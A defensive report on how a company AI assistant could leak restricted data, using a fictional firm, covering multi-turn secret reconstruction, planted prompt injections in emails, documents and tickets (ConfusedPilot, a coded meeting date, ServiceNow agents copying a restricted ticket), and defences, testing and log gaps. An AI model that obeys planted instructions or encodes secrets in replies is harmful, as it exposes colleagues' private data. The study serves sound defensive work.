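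Differential privacy suits this problem better than it suits fine-tuning, because each person contributes one salary to the total. A standard method adds random noise whose average size is the largest possible salary divided by ε. If Hollin caps salaries at £100,000 for the calculation and sets ε to 1, the average size of the noise is £100,000. That much noise would make sales support's total useless, since it is about half of that total, but it is only 0.5% of a £20 million total for the whole company. For a small department, Hollin would do better to publish a broad range, or to update the figure once a year so that one new colleague doesn't stand out.

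#### Testing whether a document exists

Balashov and colleagues point out that the difference between "I cannot provide that information" and "I don't know" can reveal whether the assistant has the information, so Ines may learn something even from a refusal. As with revealing titles and short search results, the remedy is to give the same response whether or not the document exists.

The comparable test for a fine-tuned model is membership inference. Jayaraman and colleagues' auditor used methods that generally need the probability the model gives to each word of a text. An ordinary chat window doesn't show these probabilities, and Hollin has no reason to give them to Ines, so she would find the test much harder to run than the auditor did.

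#### Reconstructing a secret over many turns

Balashov and colleagues simulated a company assistant, similar to Copilot, with access to internal documents and email. The assistant had instructions not to disclose confidential content, and a classifier checked for prompt injection. The attacker avoided direct requests and asked a series of mild questions, each based on the previous answers.

They measure progress in bits. If H(S) is the attacker's initial uncertainty about a secret S, and each answer reveals at most ℓ bits, the number of questions T must satisfy

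$$T \ge \frac{H(S)}{\ell}$$

A random nine-digit project code has about 30 bits of uncertainty, so about 30 truthful yes-or-no answers would reveal it. If Hollin has twenty equally likely pay grades, five such answers would be enough to find Ruth's.

Balashov and colleagues describe a case study in which the attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. They also report a success rate above 99% for extracting an *n*-bit secret with about *n* questions. The second result follows mostly from arithmetic, provided the assistant answers truthfully. Hollin would want to know how often a guarded model does answer, but there is little evidence on this. The paper doesn't identify the model behind these results or give the number of trials, and it refers to an evaluation section that it does not contain. Its detection figures are also inconsistent, because the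 introduction claims 96% detection with 5% false alarms, while the results table gives about 75% at the same false-alarm rate.

These attacks work only if the restricted text has already reached the model. The abstract describes extracting information "from the LLM's context", and the assistant in the nine-digit example refuses a direct request for a code that it evidently has. The paper recommends that retrieval return nothing when a user without clearance asks about a secret document. Its results therefore show the risk of asking a model to withhold text. If the permission filter had removed the report, the assistant would have had nothing to reconstruct, however many turns Ines used.

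The same mathematics shows what remains when the filter works. Let I(S; X) be the number of bits that knowing X reveals about S, and O₁ to O_T the answers Ines receives. If those answers depend on restricted data only through records she may read, then

$$I(S; O_{1:T}) \le I(S; E(u))$$

This is a standard result in information theory. Processing data can't add information about something outside it, so Ines can't learn more about a salary than her permitted records already imply, however many questions she asks. In the sales support example, those records imply the exact salary, so only a change to what Hollin publishes can protect the new colleague. The limit doesn't apply if Ines's answers draw on a mixed-permission model, someone else's cached answer or a refusal that depends on a hidden file.

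### What a verified identity can prevent

Server-side identity binding tells each component who is asking. It stops a leak only where some component can use that fact to withhold something.

| Leak | Does identity binding stop it? | What Hollin also needs |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on mixed-permission data | No, everyone uses the same weights | A list of permitted users based on every training document |
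| The wrong adapter answers | Yes, if the server chooses adapters from the session | Correctly sorted training documents |
| Shared memory or a cached answer | Only if the lookup uses the identity | Reader lists on notes, and a check of each answer's sources |
| Timing of reused computation | Only if the server separates saved work by user | Sharing limited to text that is the same for all staff |
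| Secret reconstructed from the model's input | Yes, if the permission filter runs before the model | No restricted text in the system prompt |
| Existence of a hidden document | Not by itself | The same response whether or not the document exists |
| Salary worked out from permitted totals | No, Ines may read each total | Fewer, broader or noisier published figures |

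## Planting text that a colleague's assistant will read

Suppose Hollin identifies every requester correctly, filters every search and runs every tool with the requester's own rights. Ines's session then can't return anything outside E(Ines). But she can still write in places Ruth reads, such as Ruth's inbox, the HR ticket queue, the staff wiki and shared folders. Ruth's assistant reads that text while working with Ruth's rights, which cover the salary file.

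### Four conditions for a leak

For a salary to reach Ines this way, all of the following must hold:

1. Ines can write somewhere that Ruth's assistant reads.
2. Her text enters the model's input during Ruth's session.
3. The text makes the model use restricted data in a way that Ruth did not ask for.
4. Something that depends on the data ends up where Ines can read it.

Mu and colleagues describe conditions 2 and 3 for attacks that corrupt an assistant's answers. The planted text must be close enough in meaning to the question to rank among the top results, and it must override the answer the model would otherwise give. That is enough to mislead Ruth, but stealing data also requires a way to get the data to the attacker.

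Let W, R, M and C stand for write access, retrieval, influence on the model and a return channel. The chance of a leak is

$$P(W)\; P(R \mid W)\; P(M \mid W,R)\; P(C \mid W,R,M)$$

so a zero anywhere makes the whole product zero. If the model follows planted text once in twenty times and the other conditions always hold, Ines succeeds once in twenty attempts. If nothing can travel back to her, she never succeeds, however easily the model gives in.

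| Condition | How Hollin could remove it | What Hollin would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Write access | Ruth's assistant reads only what payroll staff wrote | Help with email and tickets from everyone else |
| Retrieval | Other people's messages stay out of any session that can reach pay data | Replies that use pay data to answer a colleague's question |
| Influence | The model receives only fixed fields from Ines's text, such as a date | Help with anything she wrote in her own words |
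| Return channel | The answer appears only on Ruth's screen, and the assistant cannot send, save or open links | Drafts to colleagues and automatic updates |

Training the model to ignore planted text makes the third condition less likely but does not remove it.

Email meets most of the conditions without any effort from Ines. Anyone at Hollin can write to Ruth. When Ruth asks the assistant to draft a reply, the message goes straight into the model's input, and the reply goes back to the sender. A wiki page is less convenient for Ines because it has to rank highly for a question that Ruth happens to ask, and the answer normally stays on Ruth's screen.

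### A false sales report in 2024

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested planted documents on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker is an employee who can do no more than save a document where colleagues and Copilot can open it. In the paper's example, a saleswoman saves a fake sales report alongside her manager's genuine one, and a director then asks Copilot how sales are going.

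The fake report alone did not work, because Copilot presented both reports with a link to each, and the contradiction would have made the director suspicious. When the fake report contained a sentence claiming precedence over other documents, Copilot left out the genuine report. Other added sentences made Copilot drop the citation or refuse to discuss the subject. The saleswoman did not need access to the director's other files, but she had to wait for Copilot to index her document.

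This meets the first three conditions on a commercial product, but the answer went to the director, so the saleswoman learned nothing from it. The leaks of confidential data in *ConfusedPilot* came instead from an outdated index, which kept a file's text after the owner had deleted the file.

In the printed example, Copilot's answer combines the revenue amounts from the genuine report with the falling sales from the fake one. Either Copilot mixed the two reports, or the example is not an exact transcript.

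### Alice's reply to Bob

Bhatt and colleagues describe a scenario that includes a way back. Alice has an email assistant that searches her mailbox for useful context. Bob can send her email but can't read anything of hers. The data flow as follows:

1. Bob sends a message asking for a meeting date. It also contains an instruction that Alice does not see.
2. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, so her request and Bob's message both enter the input.
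3. The assistant searches her mailbox on the basis of both, and finds that a project earned $7 million.
4. Following Bob's instruction, the model suggests meeting on 7 May.
5. The reply goes to Bob, who reads the revenue from the date.

Bob gets the figure whether Alice reviews the draft before it goes out or the assistant sends it by itself.

Although the paper's abstract says it demonstrates attacks, this part is an illustrated scenario, not an experiment. Bhatt and colleagues do not name a model they ran it on or report the number of trials or a success rate. The scenario shows that the path is possible, but not how often a current model would follow it. The channel is also unreliable for Bob, because he cannot tell a coded date from Alice's first free day. If she is busy on 7 May and changes the date, he gets the wrong figure.

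The scenario is more convincing about human review. Alice can read the draft carefully and still approve it, since it is a polite reply with a plausible date. A meeting time can hold a surprising amount of information. With about 250 working days in a year and 16 half-hour slots in a day, the number of possible times is

$$250 \times 16 = 4{,}000 \approx 2^{12}$$

Rounded to the nearest £100, a salary between £20,000 and £100,000 has about 800 possible values. A single meeting suggestion can take more than 800 forms, so it could encode a colleague's salary. Ruth would not find the salary by reading the draft more closely, but she would probably notice if the assistant listed the salary file among the sources for a reply about a meeting.

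Bhatt and colleagues add that the same thing can happen in a shared document. Bob plants an instruction in the text, Alice asks her assistant to improve the writing, and the assistant draws on files that only she can open. Bob then reads the result there. No message has to leave Alice's account, so a company that checks only outgoing mail would miss the leak.

### Admitting only what every participant may read

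The remedy that Bhatt and colleagues propose is to check everyone's permissions before any content reaches the model. Let P be the people involved in an interaction and C the content that enters the model's input. The rule is

$$C \subseteq \bigcap_{v \in P} E(v)$$

which extends their rule for fine-tuned models to retrieved text. When Ruth replies to Ines, the assistant may use the staff handbook and Ines's own personnel record, but not the salary file. If Ruth writes to Omar in payroll, the salary file becomes available, and it disappears again if she copies Ines in. For a shared document, the rule counts everyone who can read it.

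The rule works without anyone having to recognise an attack. Alice's manager might ask for the project's revenue by email for good reasons, and Bob's hidden request could use the same words. The two requests differ in whether the person who will receive the answer is allowed to have it. Asking the model to encode the figure doesn't help Bob either, because the model never has it.

Limiting the assistant to text that both correspondents can read deprives it of useful context. Suppose Ines writes to Ruth about an error in her payslip, and the explanation is in an email that Ruth received from her own manager. Ines has never had access to that email, so the assistant can't use it, even though it contains the explanation she needs. Any particular correspondent has not seen most of the messages in a mailbox. If Bob works outside the company, there may be almost nothing that both he and Alice can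 read, and Bhatt and colleagues would have the system fall back on a general public model.

Groups make the loss worse. If each of *k* recipients may read a share *p* of the relevant passages, and their rights are independent, the share that remains is

$$p^k$$

If p is 60% and each recipient's access rights are independent, four recipients leave 13%. Colleagues in the same team tend to have overlapping rights, so the real loss should usually be smaller. Bhatt and colleagues do not measure this loss, so it is hard to say how useful an email assistant would remain under their rule.

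They allow an exception when a person reviews the drafts. Alice may then explicitly consent to including content that Bob can't read. Asking for this consent can work better than asking her to approve the finished reply, provided the question names the source. "This reply uses the salary file, which Ines may not open" would look strange to Ruth if she only wanted a meeting. When the assistant sends messages without review, it has to leave such content out.

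#### Who counts as a participant

Bhatt and colleagues define an active participant as any user involved in the interaction with the system. This definition is clear enough for a reply to Bob, but less clear when Ruth's assistant retrieves a wiki page that Ines edited last month to answer a question for Ruth alone. If Ines does not count as a participant, her text sits in the same input as the salary file, and confidentiality depends on whether the assistant can write anywhere Ines can read. If every author counts, one wiki page with forty editors would limit Ruth's assistant to what all forty may read.

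The rule also depends on knowing the readers in advance, but Ruth might ask for a private summary and forward it to the sales team an hour later. The rule doesn't stop false information either, since everyone involved was allowed to read the fake sales report in *ConfusedPilot*.

Some recent research on assistants for groups instead lets the model decide what to disclose. In *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for privacy in group conversations, the assistant belongs to one member of a group chat, and its input contains both the owner's private memory and the group's shared context. The participant rule would exclude the private memory from that input whenever the assistant writes to the group. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), one agent likewise sees what all users submit and decides what to write into the shared context. These designs may suit research on a model's judgment,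 but at Hollin a single bad decision by the model could reveal Ruth's notes to Ines.

### A ticket that recruited a second agent

A commercial case from 2025 meets all four conditions. Now Assist, ServiceNow's assistant, can include several agents with different tools. Costello, the AppOmni researcher, created a user who could open support tickets but not read other people's. The description of this user's ticket contained planted text.

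An administrator then used an agent that reads tickets and sorts them into categories. The planted text directed the task to a restricted ticket that the low-privilege user could not open. A second agent, which could read and update records, fetched that ticket's contents and copied them into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them.

Both agents ran with the administrator's rights. According to AppOmni, Now Assist agents use the rights of whoever started the interaction unless someone configures them otherwise. Hollin would want this default when Ines is asking, since it keeps her within E(Ines). But in this case it gave the administrator's rights to a task that someone else had altered.

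ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records.

The recruitment depended on three defaults: the language model supported agent discovery, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team, and published agents were discoverable by other agents. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that ServiceNow considered this behaviour intended and had clarified the risks in its documentation. The ServiceNow impersonation flaw, for which the company issued patches, is a separate issue, although CyberScoop mentions both in one article.

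The evidence is a demonstration, with no success rate or known victim. AppOmni also had a commercial interest, because on 19 November it announced a product that blocks such attacks (AppOmni, 2025). But ServiceNow did not dispute in its reply that the agents behave this way, which makes the demonstration fairly credible.

ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* describes a setting that lets an agent run as the person who invokes it but with only a listed set of roles, so an administrator's agent doesn't have to have all the administrator's rights. This would probably have stopped the agent from granting a new role. It might not have protected the restricted ticket, because an agent that sorts tickets needs some right to read them.

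The guide also gives an example of a trigger, in which a new high-priority ticket automatically starts a group of agents that runs as the person assigned to the ticket. Under a similar setup at Hollin, Ines would not have to wait for Ruth to ask anything, because opening a ticket assigned to Ruth would start a session with Ruth's rights.

### Four defences against the two attacks

The copied ticket and the coded meeting date call for different defences.

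| Defence | Restricted ticket copied into the attacker's own | Figure coded as a meeting date |
|---|---|---|
| Participant filter | Stops it if the system counts everyone who can read the ticket | Stops it |
| Limit on outgoing channels | Stops it if the check compares readers with sources | Stops it only if the check ignores the wording and looks at sources |
| Separation of untrusted text | Stops this version if the two agents cannot reach each other | Depends on what passes between the parts |
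| Human approval | Probably stops it, because the action doesn't fit the task | Fails if the person sees only the draft |

#### Limits on outgoing channels

A company can search outgoing text for secrets. *Harness-MU* (2026), a control layer for assistants with several users, compares each reply with a list of protected strings and replaces the whole reply if it finds one. If "$7 million" were on the list, this check would catch a reply containing that string but miss one that disguised the figure as a date, such as "7 May".

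A stronger check compares permissions instead of inspecting the text. As with saved summaries, the assistant may write only where every reader is allowed to see everything that entered the model's input. This applies the participant rule when the assistant writes data rather than when it reads it. Ruth can still ask her assistant about the salary file, because the check runs only when the assistant is about to send something outside their conversation. It would have blocked the ServiceNow copy, because the low-privilege user could read the destination but not the source.

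Its weakness is that restrictions accumulate. After the salary file has entered a conversation, the assistant can write almost nowhere outside payroll, even about matters unrelated to pay. Ines could also disrupt the assistant by sending text that makes it open restricted files, after which it could no longer answer her. RoyChowdhury and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the work of managing such labels had kept these systems out of practical use.

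#### Separating untrusted text

Another approach, CaMeL, works out the sequence of steps from the user's request and freezes it, so retrieved text can't add a step. Bhatt and colleagues argue that their attack would still work, because Alice's request already calls for a search and a reply, and Bob needs to change only what those steps contain. They add that coded text can get around CaMeL's policies.

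The first objection seems right for any design in which Bob's message still shapes the search. Whether the second holds depends on the policy. A policy that checks the reply's wording would miss the date, but one that tracks which documents the model had read would treat the date as restricted because the model had read the revenue email.

For ServiceNow, AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams, each limited to one task, so that the agent that sorts tickets can't call on the one that edits records. AppOmni concedes that an attacker could still misuse anything the agents left in a team can do. Alice's assistant has no second agent to separate, because reading her mail and writing replies are both part of its job.

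Hollin could divide that job. A reader without access to restricted data would turn Ines's email into a short form with entries such as "requests a meeting" and "subject: leave", and the assistant that works with Ruth's rights would receive only the form. If the form has a free-text summary, the planted instruction may survive in it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends separate agents for separate functions and strict boundaries on what one agent passes to another.

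#### Human approval

AppOmni also recommends supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action before an agent changes a record or sends an email. This suits the ticket case, because an administrator who had asked for a ticket's category would have good reason to refuse a request to copy another ticket's contents. One ServiceNow setting, off by default, can undo this protection by making all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does.

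Approval helps less as the requests become more routine. If Ruth confirms dozens of harmless updates a day, she will probably start clicking without reading. When she asked for the action herself, such as a reply to Ines, the approval screen has to show which files the assistant read.

The joint guidance recommends human approval, but also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would keep payroll data away from any agent that reads mail from other people. Hollin could give Ruth one assistant for email and another for pay data, and let her copy figures across by hand when a colleague needs one. This would take her more time, but she would see every figure before it left payroll.

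For an assistant that needs both, the participant filter is the best default for drafts to other people. The assistant can make an exception by naming the file and asking Ruth. Tools that write to tickets or shared folders also need the exit check, because people outside the conversation may read what they write. Even the separate pay assistant would need some care with its own records, because employees write some of the text in them. Ines, for example, filled in the reason box on her own leave request.

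## Testing the threat model and watching for misuse

Hollin can check most of these attack classes by asking the same questions from accounts with different rights and comparing what the server releases to each. Testers can plant fictitious records, such as an employee called Petra Vane who earns £61,347, so that a failed test does not disclose real salaries. They can also put a different nonsense word in each test document and search the logs and answers for it. The unusual salary helps to identify answers that reword the passage around it.

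### Accounts and expected results

The tests need an account with Ines's groups, one with Ruth's, and one that can log in but has no groups or personnel record, so it is entitled to nothing. They also need an expired token with Ruth's rights. An expired token with Ines's rights couldn't reveal whether the server ignores expiry times, because she gets nothing from the salary file even with a valid token.

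In this matrix, "nothing" means the server released no marked record, and "refused" means it rejected the request before any search or query ran.

| Request | Ines's rights | Ruth's rights | Empty entitlement | Ruth's rights, expired token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked passage in the staff handbook | Returned | Returned | Nothing | Refused |
| Marked row in the salary file | Nothing | Returned | Nothing | Refused |
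| Marked page in the customer folder | Returned | Nothing | Nothing | Refused |
| Own leave balance | Own row | Own row | Nothing | Refused |
| Petra Vane's personnel row, by employee number | Nothing | Returned | Nothing | Refused |
| Marked note from an HR conversation | Nothing | Returned | Nothing | Refused |
| Salary file again, with a typed claim to be Ruth | Nothing | Returned | Nothing | Refused |
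| Marked copy of pay data in the all-staff folder | Returned, a permissions fault | Returned | Nothing | Refused |

In the last row, the filter works correctly but the permissions are wrong. Testers should therefore get the expected results from the data's owners. If testers copied those results from the ACLs, the test would pass and nobody would notice the payroll copy.

The cells marked "returned" matter because a server that returned nothing to anyone would pass all the others. Baig and colleagues describe a test with this weakness. They gave their hotel server a scope containing one valid hotel and two malformed entries, and it returned no rows. But the test user had no rows at that hotel, so a server that discarded the whole scope would have produced the same result. An earlier version of another check recorded the same verdict whatever the query returned. Hollin can catch such mistakes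 by switching off the permission filter in a test copy and confirming that the tests then fail.

Other faults appear only after a particular sequence of events or when a component breaks:

| Failure case | Set-up | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Reused connection or cached answer | Ruth's account asks about Petra Vane's pay, and Ines's account asks the same question straight afterwards | Nothing for Ines |
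| Lost permission | An administrator removes Ruth's test account from payroll during a session | The salary file disappears, at the latest when the old token expires |
| Cancelled token | Testers cancel Ruth's token, then use one that the server obtained with it | Refused, at the latest when the short-lived token expires |
| Token for another service | Testers send the assistant's token to the personnel service | Refused |
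| Missing ACL | Testers index a marked chunk without its permission fields | Nothing for anyone, and an error in the log |
| Group lookup unavailable | Testers disconnect it in the test copy | An error, not an unfiltered list |
| Text planted for a colleague | Ines's account puts a harmless test instruction in a ticket that Ruth's account summarizes | No marked pay data anywhere Ines can read |

Testers should judge each result by the server's record of what it released, as Baig and colleagues did, because a model's output may not show what it has done. If the server released Petra Vane's row to Ines's session, the test has failed even if the answer leaves out her salary. If the answer contains the salary but the server has no record of releasing it, the salary may have come from a cached answer or the model's weights. A salary that matches no planted record is probably invented.

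### What zero leaks prove

The 33 clean trials of the prompt rule in the hotel experiment still allowed a true leak rate of about 10%. That limit comes from the Wilson score interval, which keeps every rate *p* that lies within *z* standard errors of the observed one. With an observed rate of zero, the highest such rate satisfies

$$p = z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{z^2}{n+z^2}$$

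where *n* is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the true rate were 10%, 33 clean trials in a row would still happen about 3% of the time.

The last column below shows the chance that Ines gets at least one leak in 100 independent attempts if the true rate equals the bound.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the leak rate | Chance of a leak in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
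| 15 | 20% | almost certain |
| 33 | 10% | almost certain |
| 100 | 3.7% | 98% |
| 380 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,840 | 0.1% | 10% |

The bound applies only to the kind of attempt tested. Repeating one question 380 times gives little evidence about other wordings, and the count restarts with each new model version. Pooling different attacks can also be misleading. If Hollin spreads 380 trials over 38 attacks, each attack gets ten, and the bound for any one of them is 28%.

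Dantuluri and Sundi sent 200,000 random or altered tokens to the authorization program they had built, and it accepted none. The formula gives an upper bound of about 0.002% on the acceptance rate, but only for tokens made that way. In another test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the identity of the program it belonged to.

A tool needs a different kind of test if users have no way to make a forbidden request through it. If Hollin's self-service leave tool has no field for an employee number, Ines can't use it to ask for Ruth's leave, so there is no success rate to estimate. Testers can check that the tool's published description has no such field, then send a handmade call that includes one and confirm that the server refuses it. Baig and colleagues checked both for their hotel argument. These checks cover every wording of Ines's question, but only for that tool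 and that version of the server, and only if she can't change the scope another way.

Hollin should run these checks at every release and treat a single failure as a bug. For behaviour that depends on the model, such as how often Ruth's assistant follows instructions planted in a ticket, Hollin needs repeated trials.

### Recording who asked and whose rights applied

The tests, and any later investigation, depend on what the server writes in its log.

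| What to record | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|
| User, device and session at the gateway | Who sent the request, whatever credentials later steps used |
| An identifier for the credential that each service received | Whose rights the service applied |
| The scope in force and the filter on the query | What the request could have reached |
| The documents and rows released | What to compare with E(u) |
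| The policy decision and the version of the rule | Why the server allowed or refused the request, even after the rule changes |
| The agent, tool and model versions | Which release to test again |

The log should contain an identifier for the token but never the token itself, because someone reading the log could reuse it. Copilot's audit record covers part of this list. Microsoft's common properties include the agent's version, the model's name and version, and message identifiers, but Microsoft lists no field for the credential a tool uses. Hollin would have to get that from the tool's own log.

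*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* adds a useful alert for answers in which a scanner finds sensitive data but the record shows no redaction. The company should treat each one as a high-priority incident.

The log in the hotel system lists the tables a query used but not the conditions it applied. A query for the wrong hotel therefore looks the same in the log as a correct one, provided the user has access to that hotel. At Hollin, such a log would show that Ruth's assistant had read the personnel table, but not which colleague it had looked up.

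Recording the wrong detail can also hide an attack. Baig and colleagues first looked for forged scopes by checking whether the session file was in its original place. This check found only five of the twelve forged scopes, because the other seven agents had edited the original file. They found all twelve by comparing the scope in force at each call with the one they had issued.

#### When the log blames the wrong person

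A log that takes the user's name from the credential will attribute every action to the credential's owner, even when someone else used it. This happened in the hotel experiment, where every trial's session file was in the same directory. Some agents called the tool server with a neighbouring trial's file, and the server logged those calls under the trial named in the file. As a result, one Claude trial that had stayed within its scope appeared to have leaked data and obeyed a planted instruction. The researchers found the false entries by their timestamps, because each trial ran once and its calls fell within a few minutes.

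Ruth's name could get into Hollin's log in similar ways if the assistant's server attached her token to Ines's request, or if Ines used the payroll agent that runs on Ruth's login. The gateway can give each request its own number, which every later service copies into its log. An investigator can then compare the user recorded at the gateway with the owner of the credential used at the database, and Hollin can raise an alert when they differ.

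That comparison won't help if Ines plants text in a document that Ruth's assistant reads, because Ruth herself sent the request. In that case, the log has to record which documents entered the model's input and who last edited them.

An investigator can blame the wrong person even when the log is complete. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) gave ten language models the simulated logs of a company where an attacker took over the account of an employee called Chris. All ten models detected the attack, but eight classed Chris as suspicious or a likely threat, even though his own normal activity continued that day on devices that didn't match the attacker's. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed the attack to somebody else using his account. If Hollin lets a model review its logs, a person should check the evidence before anyone accuses an employee.

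### Entries missing from Microsoft's logs

In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could use a file's contents in an answer without recording the file's name in the audit log. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates the fix to 17 August and says Microsoft reportedly chose not to notify customers. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists the fault as an AI incident because it made unauthorized access harder for companies to detect.

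Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that, in a retest with one document after the fix, the audit record again named the files. The fault affected the log, not the permissions, so it gave Ines no new access. But if Hollin investigated a leak from before the fix, the record could omit the payroll copy even if Copilot had read it.

A separate logging gap affected agent administration. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that, from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Microsoft did not log changes to an agent's authentication, its conversation logging, the people it was shared with, or its published version. Ruth could have shared her payroll agent with all staff without creating the log entry described in Microsoft's documentation.

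All four kinds appeared in the logs in October, but by November two had stopped appearing reliably. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells a product that monitors such logs, but it published the dates and event names, so others can repeat the test.

Hollin can test its logs by having a test account open one of the same marked records every day. If the expected entry doesn't appear, Hollin will know within a day that the log has a gap.

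### Permitted searches outside an employee's work

Ines may also look for material she is allowed to read but that is unrelated to her job. An access check can't catch this, so Hollin would have to compare her searches with what people in sales support normally need. Bargury's advice to detect misuse and react fast, reported by People Matters, depends on how well that comparison works.

There is little evidence that watching for misuse works well. Flynt's test covers 51 simulated days and 2,904 log records, 96.4% of them harmless. One employee, Tasha, read other departments' tickets, logged in at odd hours and wrote increasingly sour messages. All ten models identified her as a threat, but none correctly cited the tickets as a reason. The scoring required an exact label, so a model may have detected the ticket access but labelled it differently. The models did correctly cite her hours and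 messages, but Ines would give neither clue if she asked polite questions during the working day.

The models also accused innocent people. In a period before any misconduct began, the best models flagged one of 48 innocent employees and the worst flagged 39. Suppose Hollin has 1,000 employees, two of whom are snooping, and its system catches both and wrongly flags one in 48 of the rest. The share of flagged people who are really snooping is

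$$\frac{2}{2 + 998/48} \approx 9\%$$

Hollin would investigate about 21 innocent people to find two guilty ones. The number of innocent people could be much higher, because the 95% interval for a rate of one in 48 runs from about 0.4% to 11%. The test covered a single simulated company. It dates from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, warn that too many alerts can hide the ones that matter. They also review cases where monitoring did harm. H&M kept notes on German employees' health and family problems, and was fined €35.3 million after a network drive accidentally exposed the notes. Hollin's assistant logs could hold similar details, because people will ask about sick leave and grievances. Hollin should keep these logs out of the assistant's search index and give only a few investigators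 access to them.

In 2023 the French data protection authority fined Amazon's warehouse company €32 million after it used data from handheld scanners to monitor workers. Hollin could make a similar mistake by using security logs to measure who works hardest. A Maine law enacted in 2026 requires employers to tell staff about monitoring and its purpose, and to disclose it in job interviews. Detailed logs also create a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's point that a court case might require a company to hand over files that Copilot had only briefly consulted.

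Decoy files are less useful with an assistant than with an ordinary folder. Nobody in sales support has a good reason to open a fake salary list, but the assistant's document search might retrieve it when Ines asks an innocent question about commission. One retrieval is therefore weak evidence of misuse, while repeated questions about named colleagues' pay are stronger evidence.

Refused requests would be a better sign of misuse, but there are few to log when the tool has no field in which to enter a forbidden request. At Hollin, the remaining evidence would be the wording of Ines's questions, which is also the most private part of the log.

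Hollin could begin each investigation with the file. An alert about the payroll copy would go to the file's owner without Ines's name, and the owner would decide whether all staff should have access. Investigators would ask for the name only if the same person kept searching for pay data. The rule about names would have to be strict because a company can later extend anonymous monitoring to track individuals, as Barclays did with software that first gave managers anonymous data about time at desks.

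### Which risks to deal with first

No study has compared these risks at one company, so the order below is a judgement. It assumes that the server identifies users correctly and that the permission filter passes the tests.

| Rank | Remaining risk | Reach | Ease for Ines | Would Hollin notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Files shared too widely | Every file that is open to all staff by mistake | One ordinary question | Unlikely, because each access looks permitted |
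| 2 | A tool or agent on a wider login | Often a whole table | Easy once someone shares it | Yes, if the log shows both the user and the credential |
| 3 | Text planted for a colleague | Whatever the colleague may read | Harder, since the data needs a way back to her | Sometimes, but the log names the colleague |
| 4 | Cached answers and shared notes | Whatever colleagues recently asked about | Easy, but she can't choose what is there | Unlikely, because the database has no entry |
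| 5 | A model trained on restricted documents | Possibly many documents, but unreliably | Many attempts, with some invented answers | Unlikely, because no document access takes place |
| 6 | Facts worked out from permitted figures | A few people at a time | Simple arithmetic | Almost never |

Oversharing ranks first because it has wide reach, takes almost no effort, and leaves little warning in the log. Planted text would move up to second if Ruth's assistant could send messages or update tickets without approval. The fifth risk disappears if Hollin never trains a model on its own documents, but it would move near the top if everyone used a model trained on the salary file.

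The table leaves out typed identity claims and altered tokens because they give Ines no extra access while identity binding works. Hollin should still test them at every release, since one mistaken change to the server could make them work.
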